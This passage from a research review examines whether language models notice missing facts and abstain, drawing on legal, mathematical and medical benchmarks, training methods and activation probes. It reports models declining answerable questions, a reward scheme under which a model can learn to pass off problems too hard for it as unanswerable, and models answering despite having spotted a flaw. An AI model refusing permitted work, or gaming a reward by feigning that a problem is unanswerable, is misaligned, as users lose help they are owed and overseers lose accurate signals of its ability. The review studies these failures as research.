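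which means that k must be greater than about 1.1. Nobody has measured k for legal research, but a wrong citation can lead to a fine, while an unnecessary review costs a lawyer only the time to look something up.

The test covers one artificial kind of missing information. As Demir notes, a lawyer may also find that a later court has overruled a case, that it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or that it doesn't exist. A model could do well on these questions by matching a holding to the surrounding passage and still cite an overruled case.

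### A rule that depends on another rule

Statutes create a different kind of missing authority, because one provision often relies on a definition in another. Under South Korean fire-safety law, a floor counts as "windowless" if its qualifying openings add up to no more than one-thirtieth of its floor area. A windowless floor needs extra equipment, such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree refers to a decree under the Building Act for how to measure floor area, and that decree measures to the centre lines of the walls.

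In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) made 3,395 multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions like these. They gave five models either both provisions or only the one that refers to the other, and told them to choose "cannot be determined" if the evidence was insufficient. They had first discarded 1,076 questions that a reader could answer from one provision alone.

Given both provisions, the models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. When the second provision was missing, GPT-4o correctly abstained on 72% and the four open models on 43% to 54%. All five models are fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

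Chae and colleagues also gave two of the open models further training on legal texts. The models became more accurate when they had both provisions or neither, but they abstained less often when one was missing. The researchers conclude that legal training made the models overconfident.

The models may also have been recalling definitions from training. Without any documents, the five models still answered 56% to 67% of the questions correctly, so they must already have learned many of the missing definitions. Further training on legal texts may have taught them more. The test marks a model wrong even if it correctly recalls how to measure floor area, because the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. This strict standard is reasonable because Korea reorganised its fire codes in 2022 and a model may have learned the old version. But the test can't show how many of the answers were invented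 and how many were correctly recalled.

A checklist should catch this kind of gap easily, because the provision names the rule it depends on, and a program can follow each reference and report any it can't find. Finding every relevant provision from a user's question is harder. Chae and colleagues improved their search by following links between provisions, but the top ten results still contained only 53–55% of the provisions needed, compared with 49–54% before. Following references also can't find a precedent that nobody has cited.

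### Is a trampoline landscaping?

A contractor is insured for "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline, a child is injured on it, and her family sues him. Whether the insurer has to pay may depend on whether installing the trampoline counts as landscaping. When a case like this reached a federal appeals court, Judge Kevin Newsom asked a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he found the reply helpful, although the case was decided on another issue.

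*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge who asks a language model what a word means assumes that the word has one correct meaning. If ordinary speakers disagree about the meaning, a useful reply would mention the disagreement.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 insurance disputes of this kind to 15 models and phrased each question in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the contractor was covered, whether he was not covered, and whether the model agreed that he was covered. The models gave consistent verdicts in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, and five of those nine came from GPT-4.

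Some of the phrasings, such as "do you disagree" followed by a statement containing "not", would confuse people too. But even without the four phrasings that caused the most reversals, verdicts were consistent in only 33% of cases. A lawyer could therefore try different wordings until the model gave the answer they wanted. Most of the models had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

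A model's changeable answers might still be useful if they changed mainly on questions that divide people. Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with about 30 human judgments on each dispute. Using the plain yes-or-no question and the best cut-off for GPT-4's probabilities, they could predict the majority's view 83% of the time, while always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

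Some of the errors were on questions that people found fairly clear. In one, an artist fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

The human participants could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between yes and no. The experiment therefore shows that the models' verdicts were unreliable, but it doesn't show that they would still have called a disputed word clear if they had been given the third option.

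### Asking the same question twenty times

A model can give different answers to an identically worded legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 federal appeals on which the judges had disagreed, including the best arguments for each side. For each case, they asked each of three models 20 times which party should win, using settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

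A legal expert who compared conflicting answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The answers conflicted because they weighted the arguments differently. Sound analysis may be the most anyone can expect from a single answer to an open question, but a user who asks only once sees one confident opinion and no sign that a second answer might reach the opposite conclusion.

Stability was also a poor guide to whether the law was settled. Claude named the same winner all 20 times on nearly 90% of these questions, although judges had disagreed about every one. Overall, it agreed with the court only 53% of the time. The three models were rarely all unstable on the same question. This happened on 24 of the 500, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

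To learn whether models recognise hard cases, researchers need to include easy ones and let the models say that the law is unsettled. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did neither. They also used dissent to identify hard cases, as *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) does. Dissent is an imperfect guide, because judges may disagree in a case that most lawyers consider clear or decide a difficult one unanimously. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports that dissent rates can't establish how many cases are easy. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) describes earlier work that used split votes at the European Court of Human Rights to test whether models recognise uncertainty, but notes that this doesn't test whether the legal materials supplied are sufficient.

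### Following the rule when there is one

Consistency is more useful when the law gives an answer. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had used with 31 American federal judges. They varied whether the lower court's decision followed precedent and whether the description of the defendant was sympathetic. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. A sympathetic description influenced the judges but not GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

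In a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law applied to a case, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. But applying a clear rule correctly doesn't show what a model does when the rule doesn't settle the question. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner argued that people should still decide close cases, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

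A checklist only partly helps with an unclear rule, as the Colorado pay cut shows. Under the state's guidance, officials should consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, how the business is doing, and whether similar workers accepted the cut. A checklist can make sure that someone collects these facts, but two careful officials with the same facts could still disagree about whether a cut from $35 to $25 was unreasonable. SPEC would mark the item as satisfied or not, and an official who saw only the result might not realise that it was a matter of judgment.

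Stricter methods have the same limit. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating law into formal statements that a computer can check like a mathematical proof. It argues that much legal practice is determinate once the facts are settled, but concedes that legal questions often have competing interpretations. Someone must choose an interpretation before the computer can check it.

Grading rules can also fail to distinguish an unqualified answer from a careful one. Under the annotation instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), any response that gives a legal conclusion counts as an attempted answer, even with caveats. This prevents a model from getting credit for abstaining when it has answered. But it also puts a plain "yes" in the same category as a reply that sets out both meanings of "landscaping" and says which one a court would probably adopt.

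### People who don't know which facts matter

Most of these tests start from facts that someone with legal knowledge has already selected. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that these tests therefore show how well a model might serve a lawyer, not someone without one. About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer. In New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

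Federal judges and court clerks report that people without lawyers often omit important facts or bury them in a long story. In an experiment that Lou and Shin describe, lawyers and laypeople each wrote a claim from the same facts. The laypeople were worse at reporting the relevant details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the laypeople's claims lower on average. Since the laypeople had all the facts, their difficulty was knowing which ones to use.

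Lou and Shin also added typing errors and irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 law-exam questions, and three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate. This supports their point about messy writing, but the questions still contained every necessary fact, so the experiment doesn't show what models do when a person leaves out the fact that decides the case. They also counted only correct answers, so a model that sensibly abstained would have scored no better than one that guessed.

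A checklist can help someone who doesn't know which facts matter only if it is the right one. Suppose a woman writes that she quit her job and asks whether she can claim unemployment benefit. She doesn't mention that her manager told her to resign or be fired, because she thinks only the resignation counts. A checklist for people who quit may include a question about why she left, and her answer could reveal the threat. If the list covers only changes to her pay or hours, a model could complete it and tell her she doesn't qualify, although the law may treat a forced resignation as a dismissal. An experienced adviser would ask her to describe her last day at work before choosing a checklist.

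*LexPilot* (2026) tests whether models ask good questions when they advise laypeople on Chinese civil cases. Under its grading instructions, a question counts only if it concerns a legal issue or fact needed to resolve the dispute and the case file contains enough information for the layperson to answer it. The second condition makes the test practical to run, but it also means a model gets no credit for asking about a receipt that the file doesn't mention, even if a lawyer would have asked for it first.

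## Training models on mathematics and testing them in other domains

Researchers can test directly whether recognising missing information transfers between domains by training a model on incomplete mathematics problems and testing it on other subjects. Three studies did this with almost entirely mathematical training problems. Two others used different training data but help to explain the results. After the mathematical training, the models abstained much more often, including on other subjects. It is less clear whether they became better at judging when to abstain.

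### From competition problems to aliens

Answer-only training makes models reluctant to say "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect and tried a simple remedy in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They took about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini model make some of them unanswerable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged that 87% had no answer, though their agreement was only moderate.

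They then trained four small models by reinforcement learning, once on solvable problems only and once with 10% of them replaced by unanswerable ones. Answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem earned the same reward as correctly answering a solvable one. To see whether the effect went beyond mathematics, they asked the models 1,032 factual questions that have no known answer, such as where all the aliens are. The table shows how often each model declined to answer.

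| Model | Factual questions, solvable training only | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable training | Word problems, solvable training only | Word problems, 10% unanswerable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 8% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 70% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 0% | 4% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. The test can't establish this because every factual question was unanswerable, so a model that replied "I don't know" whenever a question wasn't about mathematics would have scored 100%. The researchers did test solvable mathematics, where accuracy on primary-school problems fell by up to 5 percentage points, but they didn't test answerable factual questions.

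Three of the four models declined factual questions more often than unanswerable word problems, which were much closer to their training. Perhaps a question about aliens is more obviously unanswerable, or the models had become reluctant to answer factual questions in general. Either way, nobody could supply a missing fact that would settle where the aliens are, so the result shows that "I don't know" spread to a different kind of unanswerable question, but not that the models could spot a missing fact in a new subject.

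Some of the increase also reversed an earlier drop. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems. Training on solvable problems reduced that to 8%, which is the baseline for the gain in the table.

### An explicit decision to answer or stop

A model can identify missing information and still answer, so Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first lists the known information and what it must find, then checks whether anything is missing, and then writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and explain what is missing. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The model has to find how many slices are left, but the problem doesn't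 give the total, so the model stops.

The models were first trained to imitate 1,091 examples of this format written by another language model. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, where a response earned one point for using the format, one for acting on its written verdict, and a further score for the result. The table shows the total for a response that earns the first two points, excluding a small adjustment for length.

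| Problem | Response | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Correct answer | 3 |
| Complete | Wrong answer | 2 |
| Complete | Abstains | 1 |
| Missing premise | Abstains | 3 |
| Missing premise | Answers | 2 |

Imitation alone made one of the two models too cautious, so it abstained on 23% of complete problems. Reinforcement learning reduced this rate to about 5%.

Gu and colleagues tested the models on additional incomplete mathematics problems and on four sets from AbstentionBench, which cover mathematics, history, graduate-level science and medicine. They compared Judge-Then-Solve with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the result, and with an instruction to check for missing information. The d′ figures below are calculated from their published rates.

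| Model and method | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should not | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, result-only reward | 52.7% | 0.6% | 2.58 |
| DeepSeek 14B, instruction | 52.7% | 0.4% | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 7.6% | 2.63 |
| Qwen3 30B, result-only reward | 63.6% | 1.0% | 2.67 |
| Qwen3 30B, instruction | 65.8% | 1.2% | 2.66 |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 5.3% | 2.21 |

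Before training, the models abstained on about a fifth of the incomplete questions and never on the complete ones. Judge-Then-Solve produced by far the most correct abstentions. But its ability to distinguish incomplete questions from complete ones (d′) was about the same as the simpler methods' for DeepSeek and lower for Qwen, so its advantage seems to come from abstaining more readily. The d′ figures are rough because they depend on very few needless abstentions and mix several subjects.

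The method closed the detection-to-abstention gap. When the DeepSeek model's reasoning identified missing information, the model abstained 99.8% of the time, up from 41%. This is partly due to the format, which makes the model write a verdict and rewards it for following that verdict. The model also detected missing information in 89% of incomplete questions, up from 45%, but a model that wrote "UNANSWERABLE" more readily on every question would show the same rise.

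Gu and colleagues give medicine as a main reason for their work and say that the gains extend to MediQ, the medical set, but they publish no separate figures for it. Every result is an average across subjects, including mathematics, weighted by the number of questions. A large gain in mathematics could therefore hide a small one in medicine, where Kirichenko and colleagues had found abstention close to zero.

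### Ten updates on one phone call

Li and Gu, two members of the same team, later tried a much smaller intervention. In the main experiment of AbstentionOPSD, they trained models on a single problem, the phone-call problem that omits the opening rate, and never told the models that it was unanswerable.

Their method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy never changes and is given a short instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't. The student copy gets the payphone problem without the instruction and generates 32 responses. At each word of a response, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for every possible next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After ten such updates, the student is tested without the instruction.

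This technique is called distillation. If S(w) is the probability that the student gives to a next word w, and T(w) is the teacher's probability for the same word, the difference that training tries to reduce is

D = Σ S(w) ln[S(w) / T(w)]

Suppose the student has written "The opening rate isn't given, so" and there are only two ways to continue. It gives an 80% chance to making an assumption and 20% to stopping, while the teacher gives 30% and 70%. Then

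D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.53

If both copies gave the same probabilities, D would be zero and the student would have nothing to learn. On a solvable problem, their probabilities are mostly similar because the instruction to answer has little effect. Li and Gu think this is why Qwen3-4B learned more from the payphone problem than from a single pass through 1,120 mixed problems.

The test contained 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. The model's correct abstentions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, and its needless abstentions rose from none to 3.2%. The larger Qwen3-8B improved almost as much, from 47.8% to 85.9%, with 2.6% needless abstentions. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached only 64.1%, and its overall accuracy had peaked after the fourth update.

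Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on unanswerable graduate science questions nearly tripled to 72.5% (29 of 40), and its rate on unanswerable history questions also rose substantially. The student became more cautious than its teacher, the original model with the instruction, which abstained on 74.8% of all the unanswerable questions and 0.6% of the answerable ones. Training therefore did more than make the student behave as if it still had the instruction.

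### The missing sentence matters, the mathematics doesn't

Ten updates towards the teacher might have made the model more hesitant whatever the prompt. To check, Li and Gu trained other copies of Qwen3-4B, each on a different single prompt. These included the payphone problem with its opening rate restored and an easy sum about apples. They also wrote five short prompts that lacked information but contained no mathematics, such as one asking which of several unlabelled items comes first in an unspecified order. Another prompt asked only for an answer to "a general question".

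The table shows the results. The last three columns give the share of all questions, answerable or not, that the model handled correctly.

| Training prompt | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should not | Mathematics exams | History | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payphone, rate missing | 86.1% | 3.2% | 93.2% | 74.4% | 58.8% |
| Payphone, rate restored | 45.8% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 52.6% | 35.0% |
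| Apples, complete | 60.9% | 0.3% | 80.5% | 57.7% | 40.0% |
| Five prompts without mathematics (average) | 76.7% | 5.4% | 79.5% | 77.7% | 64.2% |
| "A general question" | 76.2% | 0.6% | 88.7% | 82.1% | 70.0% |

With one sentence restored, training no longer raised abstentions on the unanswerable questions above the untrained model's 47.0%. This is strong evidence that the missing rate caused the change. Li and Gu count the apples problem as a failure, but training on it still raised correct abstentions by about 14 percentage points, even though the problem has an answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from imitating a teacher that was allowed to abstain.

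Two more of their training problems work as accidental controls. They ranked 599 supposedly unanswerable problems by how much the student and teacher disagreed, and trained on the two with the least disagreement. Neither had much effect (49.3% and 47.3%). They explain that such problems are intricate enough to make even the teacher hesitate. But both problems have answers:

- In one, a triangle has one angle twice the smallest and another three times the smallest. The angles add up to 180 degrees, so they are 30, 60 and 90, and the largest is 90.
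- In the other, someone with seven bags of coins finds a bag of 53 and shares all the coins equally among the eight bags. The total is over 200 and divisible by 8, so it is at least 208, and the smallest possible number before the find is 155.

Both problems were still solvable after a sentence was deleted. Training on them did not raise abstention much, which supports the claim that the training prompt must really lack information.

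On average, the prompts without mathematics worked slightly better than the payphone problem in history and science, and they also improved the model's results in mathematics. Apparently, any prompt that makes the two copies disagree about whether to answer can change the same general tendency. So the payphone problem doesn't seem to work by teaching a mathematical skill that is useful in other domains.

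### Noticing more or answering less

Li and Gu conclude that their training changed whether the model acts when it detects that information is missing, but did not change its ability to detect this.

Probes were fitted to the original model's internal activity to distinguish solvable problems from unanswerable ones. On problems not used for fitting, the probes ranked a random unanswerable problem above a random solvable one 95.7% of the time (a measure called AUROC). The same probes scored 95.5% on the trained model, so the information they relied on had barely changed. All the problems were mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether detection changed in history or science.

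They also had another language model read the written reasoning on the 404 unanswerable questions. The table shows the counts of what that model found in Qwen3-4B's responses before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a flaw but gave an unsupported answer | 135 | 16 |
| Identified a flaw and did not do so | 181 | 340 |
| Did not identify a flaw | 88 | 48 |

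The largest change is that the model stopped answering questions it had already identified as flawed. It also identified a flaw in 40 more questions than before, which accounts for perhaps a quarter of the improvement. Li and Gu therefore overstate the case when they treat detection as unchanged.

Even that quarter is uncertain, because it isn't always clear whether a model has noticed that information is missing. One graduate physics question consists only of "What is its oscillation frequency?" and four formulas. The untrained model wrote that the question didn't specify the system, then guessed a familiar one from magnetic resonance and chose the formula for it. The judge decided that the model hadn't recognised the missing information, though many readers would say it had.

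Signal-detection figures support their main conclusion. The untrained model made no needless abstentions, so its d′ has no exact value, but counting half an abstention instead of zero gives about 2.9. After training, d′ was still about 2.9, while c had fallen from about 1.5 to 0.4. The model had become much more willing to abstain but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern when they nudged models towards "yes".

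Li and Gu also gave the trained model 64 harmless requests that contained alarming words or dealt with sensitive subjects. It refused none of them, so the change wasn't a general tendency to refuse.

The overall rate of needless abstention was 3.2%, or 11 questions, but Li and Gu don't report how many came from each subject, so it is hard to say whether the rate rose more in the unfamiliar ones. They warn that longer training raises needless abstention on graduate science, where a model may treat a question it can't answer as one that lacks information. If all 11 were science questions, the rate in that subject would be 28% (11 of 40).

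### When abstention fails to spread

Zhou, Jin and colleagues report a less encouraging result in *When Silence Is Golden* (February 2026). They trained models on questions about time, each with a long passage to consult. One example asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the right reply is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named a husband.

They then tested the models on HellaSwag (everyday situations), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and SQuAD (questions about short passages). The table gives the numbers of correct and needless abstentions, in that order, for models trained on the easier time questions. HellaSwag and MMLU each have about 240 unanswerable questions, and SQuAD has 1,531.

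| Model and training | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 7 / 44 | 17 / 60 | 193 / 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitating correct replies | 33 / 134 | 42 / 92 | 1,062 / 330 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 36 / 267 | 18 / 103 | 1,266 / 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, imitating correct replies | 43 / 161 | 28 / 133 | 1,052 / 665 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 5 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 11 / 4 |

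Here the researchers measured needless abstentions in the new subjects, and for the larger model they rose in all three. On HellaSwag, imitation added 26 correct abstentions and 90 needless ones. On SQuAD it added 869 correct and 311 needless, a much better ratio. SQuAD is also the test most like the training, because both involve checking a passage for an answer. These results look like near transfer, with little or no transfer to the more distant tests.

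Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated abstention on all three tests, even though it had increased correct abstention on the easier time questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalise, although the tendency to answer did carry over to these tests. Only 12.4% of the training questions had no answer, and a correct answer could earn twice the reward of a correct abstention. When the researchers raised the share of unanswerable questions to half, the model abstained on every question.

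This doesn't directly contradict the payphone result, because the subject, the models and the method all differed. Li and Gu's student model imitated a teacher that rarely abstained without reason. Zhou and colleagues' model also began by imitating, using worked answers from OpenAI's o1 model. But the reward used later in its training favoured nearly always answering with one mixture of questions, and led it to abstain every time with another. Training on unanswerable questions can evidently make a model either more or less willing to answer.

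### Medical examples in the training data

A gain in medicine is evidence of transfer from mathematics only if the model wasn't also trained on medicine. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) doesn't meet this condition. It trained a model with 3 billion parameters in two stages. The model first learned to imitate 4,600 worked examples from many subjects, including medical reasoning. It then learned by reinforcement from Shi and colleagues' mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The paper's main test draws on the same collections as the worked examples.

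Liang and colleagues report that the finished model handles unanswerable questions much better than the original. Any improvement on medical questions could come from the medical examples in the training data. Comparing the model's scores on medical questions just before and just after the mathematical stage would come closer to measuring transfer.

Their reward is still worth copying, because it gives a higher score for correctly identifying the missing information. In one of their problems, a positive number x satisfies cos(arctan x) = x, and the model has to find x² + y. The equation determines x, so x² is about 0.618, but nothing defines y. A model that says only "I don't know" gets 0.3 points, and one that also explains that y is undefined gets 1. A model that says the missing information concerns x gets at most 0.3.

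### The threshold inside the reward

These reward schemes also fix how sure a model should be that information is missing before it abstains. The calculation is the same as for a treatment threshold. Let p be the probability that a problem lacks information, and suppose the model is certain to solve it if it is complete. Under Gu and colleagues' reward, abstaining earns 3p + 1(1 − p) on average and answering earns 2p + 3(1 − p). Abstaining is better when

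3p + (1 − p) > 2p + 3(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Liang and colleagues' scheme deducts a point for a needless abstention and gives the same threshold, if the model can name the missing fact. If it can't, the threshold rises to 87%. Under Shi and colleagues' reward it is 50%.

That last figure falls sharply when a problem is hard. If the model has only a 10% chance of solving a complete problem, Shi and colleagues' reward favours "I don't know" as soon as the chance of missing information passes 9%. A wrong answer and a needless abstention both earn nothing, so the model loses little by abstaining on problems it would probably get wrong. It can therefore learn to treat problems that are too hard for it as if they were unanswerable. The difference matters in medicine, where a model that lacks knowledge should refer the patient to someone who has it, but one that lacks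 a test result should ask for the test.

Unlike a treatment threshold, none of these thresholds depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the methods that use a reward, a sum about pizza carries the same reward as one about apples. Li and Gu's method uses no reward, and its student model learns its standard from a teacher model whose instruction doesn't mention stakes. A model might combine a general habit of checking for gaps with what it has already learned about medical risk, but these experiments give no evidence either way.

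### New subjects, familiar gaps

Li and Gu took their history and science questions from AbstentionBench, as did Gu and colleagues. Each question in that collection is either answerable or unanswerable, and many of the unanswerable ones, including MediQ's, lack context. The models were therefore tested on a familiar kind of flaw in a different subject.

The wording of a question often shows that something is missing. A reader can see without knowing physics that "its oscillation frequency" refers to something absent, just as "that price" does in the payphone problem. This may explain why the prompt about "a general question", which contains no facts and only refers to a question that isn't there, led to better results in history and science than the payphone problem did. A hospital record with no potassium result seldom contains wording that refers to the missing result.

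A yes-or-no label also leaves out cases where more information wouldn't help. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning about patient records, offers four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate because data are lacking, and indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. A model has to choose the right one, so it can't get full marks by attributing every doubtful case to missing data. The test also reports needless abstentions separately from definite verdicts on undecidable cases. It would be a good test for a model trained on the payphone problem.

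None of the three studies that trained only on mathematics tested legal questions or cases where information can be more or less sufficient. Shi and colleagues list legal questions and clinical decisions as areas that still need testing.

### A cleaner test

A controlled experiment could use existing methods and tests. Researchers would train some copies of a model on arithmetic problems with a necessary sentence missing, and other copies on the same problems with that sentence restored. No copy would see medical or legal examples during this training. A copy without this training would take the tests twice, with and without an instruction to abstain when information is missing, because that instruction alone had a large effect on Qwen3-4B.

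For medicine, researchers could test the copies on ClinDet-Bench, in which some incomplete records settle a risk score and others don't. If training raised abstention equally on both, the model would have learned to react to blanks or simply to abstain more. If abstention rose only on the unsettled records, the model would have become better at working out whether a missing item could change the answer, which would be evidence of transfer. For law, they could use Afane and colleagues' unemployment claims, which include both complete and incomplete files. For each subject, the researchers would need to report both unnecessary abstentions and answers given without enough information, and to check whether the model asks for the fact that an official would need.

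Tests of graded sufficiency need cases in which the facts stay the same and the stakes change. Researchers could give the trained copies the three versions of the blood-clot case that Djulbegovic and colleagues gave to doctors. They could also present the same legal dispute twice, changing only which side has the burden of proof. A copy that had learned only to look for missing facts should give the same reply to every version of a case, because the same facts are missing from each.

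## Whether one internal signal marks every kind of unanswerable question

Training on the payphone problem made Qwen3-4B abstain more in history and science as well as in mathematics. One possible reason is that the model has a single internal signal for "this can't be answered", whatever the subject, and the training taught it to act on that signal. Researchers have looked for such a signal with probes. The signals they found in one collection of questions also work well on similar collections, but less reliably on different kinds of questions.

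### Train a probe here, test it there

As a language model reads a question, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and revises them layer by layer. A probe takes the activations h at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and combines them into one score:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score s is high for the unanswerable questions in one dataset and low for the answerable ones. Then they freeze the weights and score the questions in a different dataset. If the unanswerable questions still score higher than the answerable ones, the model's internal representations of unanswerable questions in the two datasets have something in common.

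Suppose two unanswerable questions score 9 and 6, and two answerable ones score 7 and 2. The unanswerable question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.75 if all four rose by 10. But a program that abstained above a score of 6.5 would then abstain on every question.

A probe can also score well by detecting differences in wording rather than whether a question is answerable. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained a classifier that counts words and uses no language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware, the 2023 collection that includes questions about the origin of the universe. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, so vocabulary alone is enough to separate most of them. A probe that scores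 0.99 there may have learned little more than the difference between trivia and philosophy. Pairs of nearly identical questions guard against this. On two datasets of such pairs, counting words did no better than chance.

### Six datasets, six models

Kamiński and colleagues used two datasets for each of three kinds of unanswerable question. Two contained mathematical problems with missing information, including the competition problems that Shi and colleagues had altered. Another two, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, contained questions about a passage that lacked the answer. The last two, SelfAware and KUQ, contained questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it.

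Probes trained on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters had average scores of 0.94 to 0.98 on new questions from their own dataset. The table shows their results outside that dataset.

| Transfer | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Between the two mathematics sets | 0.77–0.97 |
| Between the two reading sets | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between mathematics and SQuAD | 0.38–0.94 |
| Between mathematics and MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
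| From SelfAware to the competition problems | 0.46–0.57 |

The first two rows are good evidence of a common signal within each kind. Transfer between mathematics and reading depended on the model and the layer probed. An AUROC of 0.17 means the probe mostly ranked the questions backwards. When Kamiński and colleagues first chose the layer using four of the datasets, transfer between mathematics and reading ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding the other two datasets changed the chosen layer in three of the six models, and the lowest results fell sharply.

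The last row suggests that models represent questions nobody can answer in a separate way. KUQ can't confirm this because it has the same flaw as SelfAware, and a word-counting classifier trained on either one works well on the other. The researchers therefore removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict. The SelfAware probe then scored 0.77 to 0.80 on the competition problems in three of the six models, so differences in wording may have hidden something the two kinds share. In the other three, it stayed at 0.65 or below. The researchers leave the question open, since their comparison of the directions of the two kinds of signal also changed with how they scaled the activations.

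The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) raised the question of whether abstention could be a general capability that works across subjects. Kamiński and colleagues offer their results as a partial answer, but none of their six datasets is medical or legal. The reading datasets come closest, because checking a passage for an answer resembles checking a medical or legal file. But their questions specify which fact to find, and a doctor often has to work that out.

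### When the facts arrive one at a time

In conversation, a question can start out unanswerable and become answerable. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. In one, Maria bakes six trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each, raising $108. Nobody can work out that total until the user has mentioned all four facts.

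Probes trained on single questions failed when applied to conversations without retraining. At the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, their AUROCs were 0.20 to 0.55 on three of the four models tested. In 74% to 98% of conversations, they switched to "sufficient" too early, typically by one or two turns. Probes trained on conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but a classifier that counted the words in the user's messages reached 0.91.

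The researchers then used the probes trained on conversations to decide when a model should stop and ask a question, which a simulated user answered. The table shows how often each model's final result was correct.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 76% | 81% | 46% | 77% |
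| Recap of the user's messages before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |
| Ask when the probe signals a gap | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Ask whenever a fact really is missing | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Ask at random moments | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |

The probe's timing was far better than chance, but using it did not reliably beat a prompt or a recap. Better detection would have added little, since even perfect timing raised success by at most 8 percentage points. One reason is that the models corrected themselves. In the muffin conversation, the probe missed the gap at the third turn and Qwen answered $144, then changed this to $108 after the donation was mentioned. The early mistake did not lower the score because only the final answer counts, but a patient might act on the first answer.

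Probes also did worse than a one-line prompt at deciding whether to abstain on individual questions. The probes had been trained on other kinds of question, and their thresholds didn't carry over. In the two models examined in detail, the probe triggered abstention on 94% to 99% of mathematical problems and on none of the SQuAD questions, even though it usually ranked the questions within each dataset better than chance.

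### Turning the signal up

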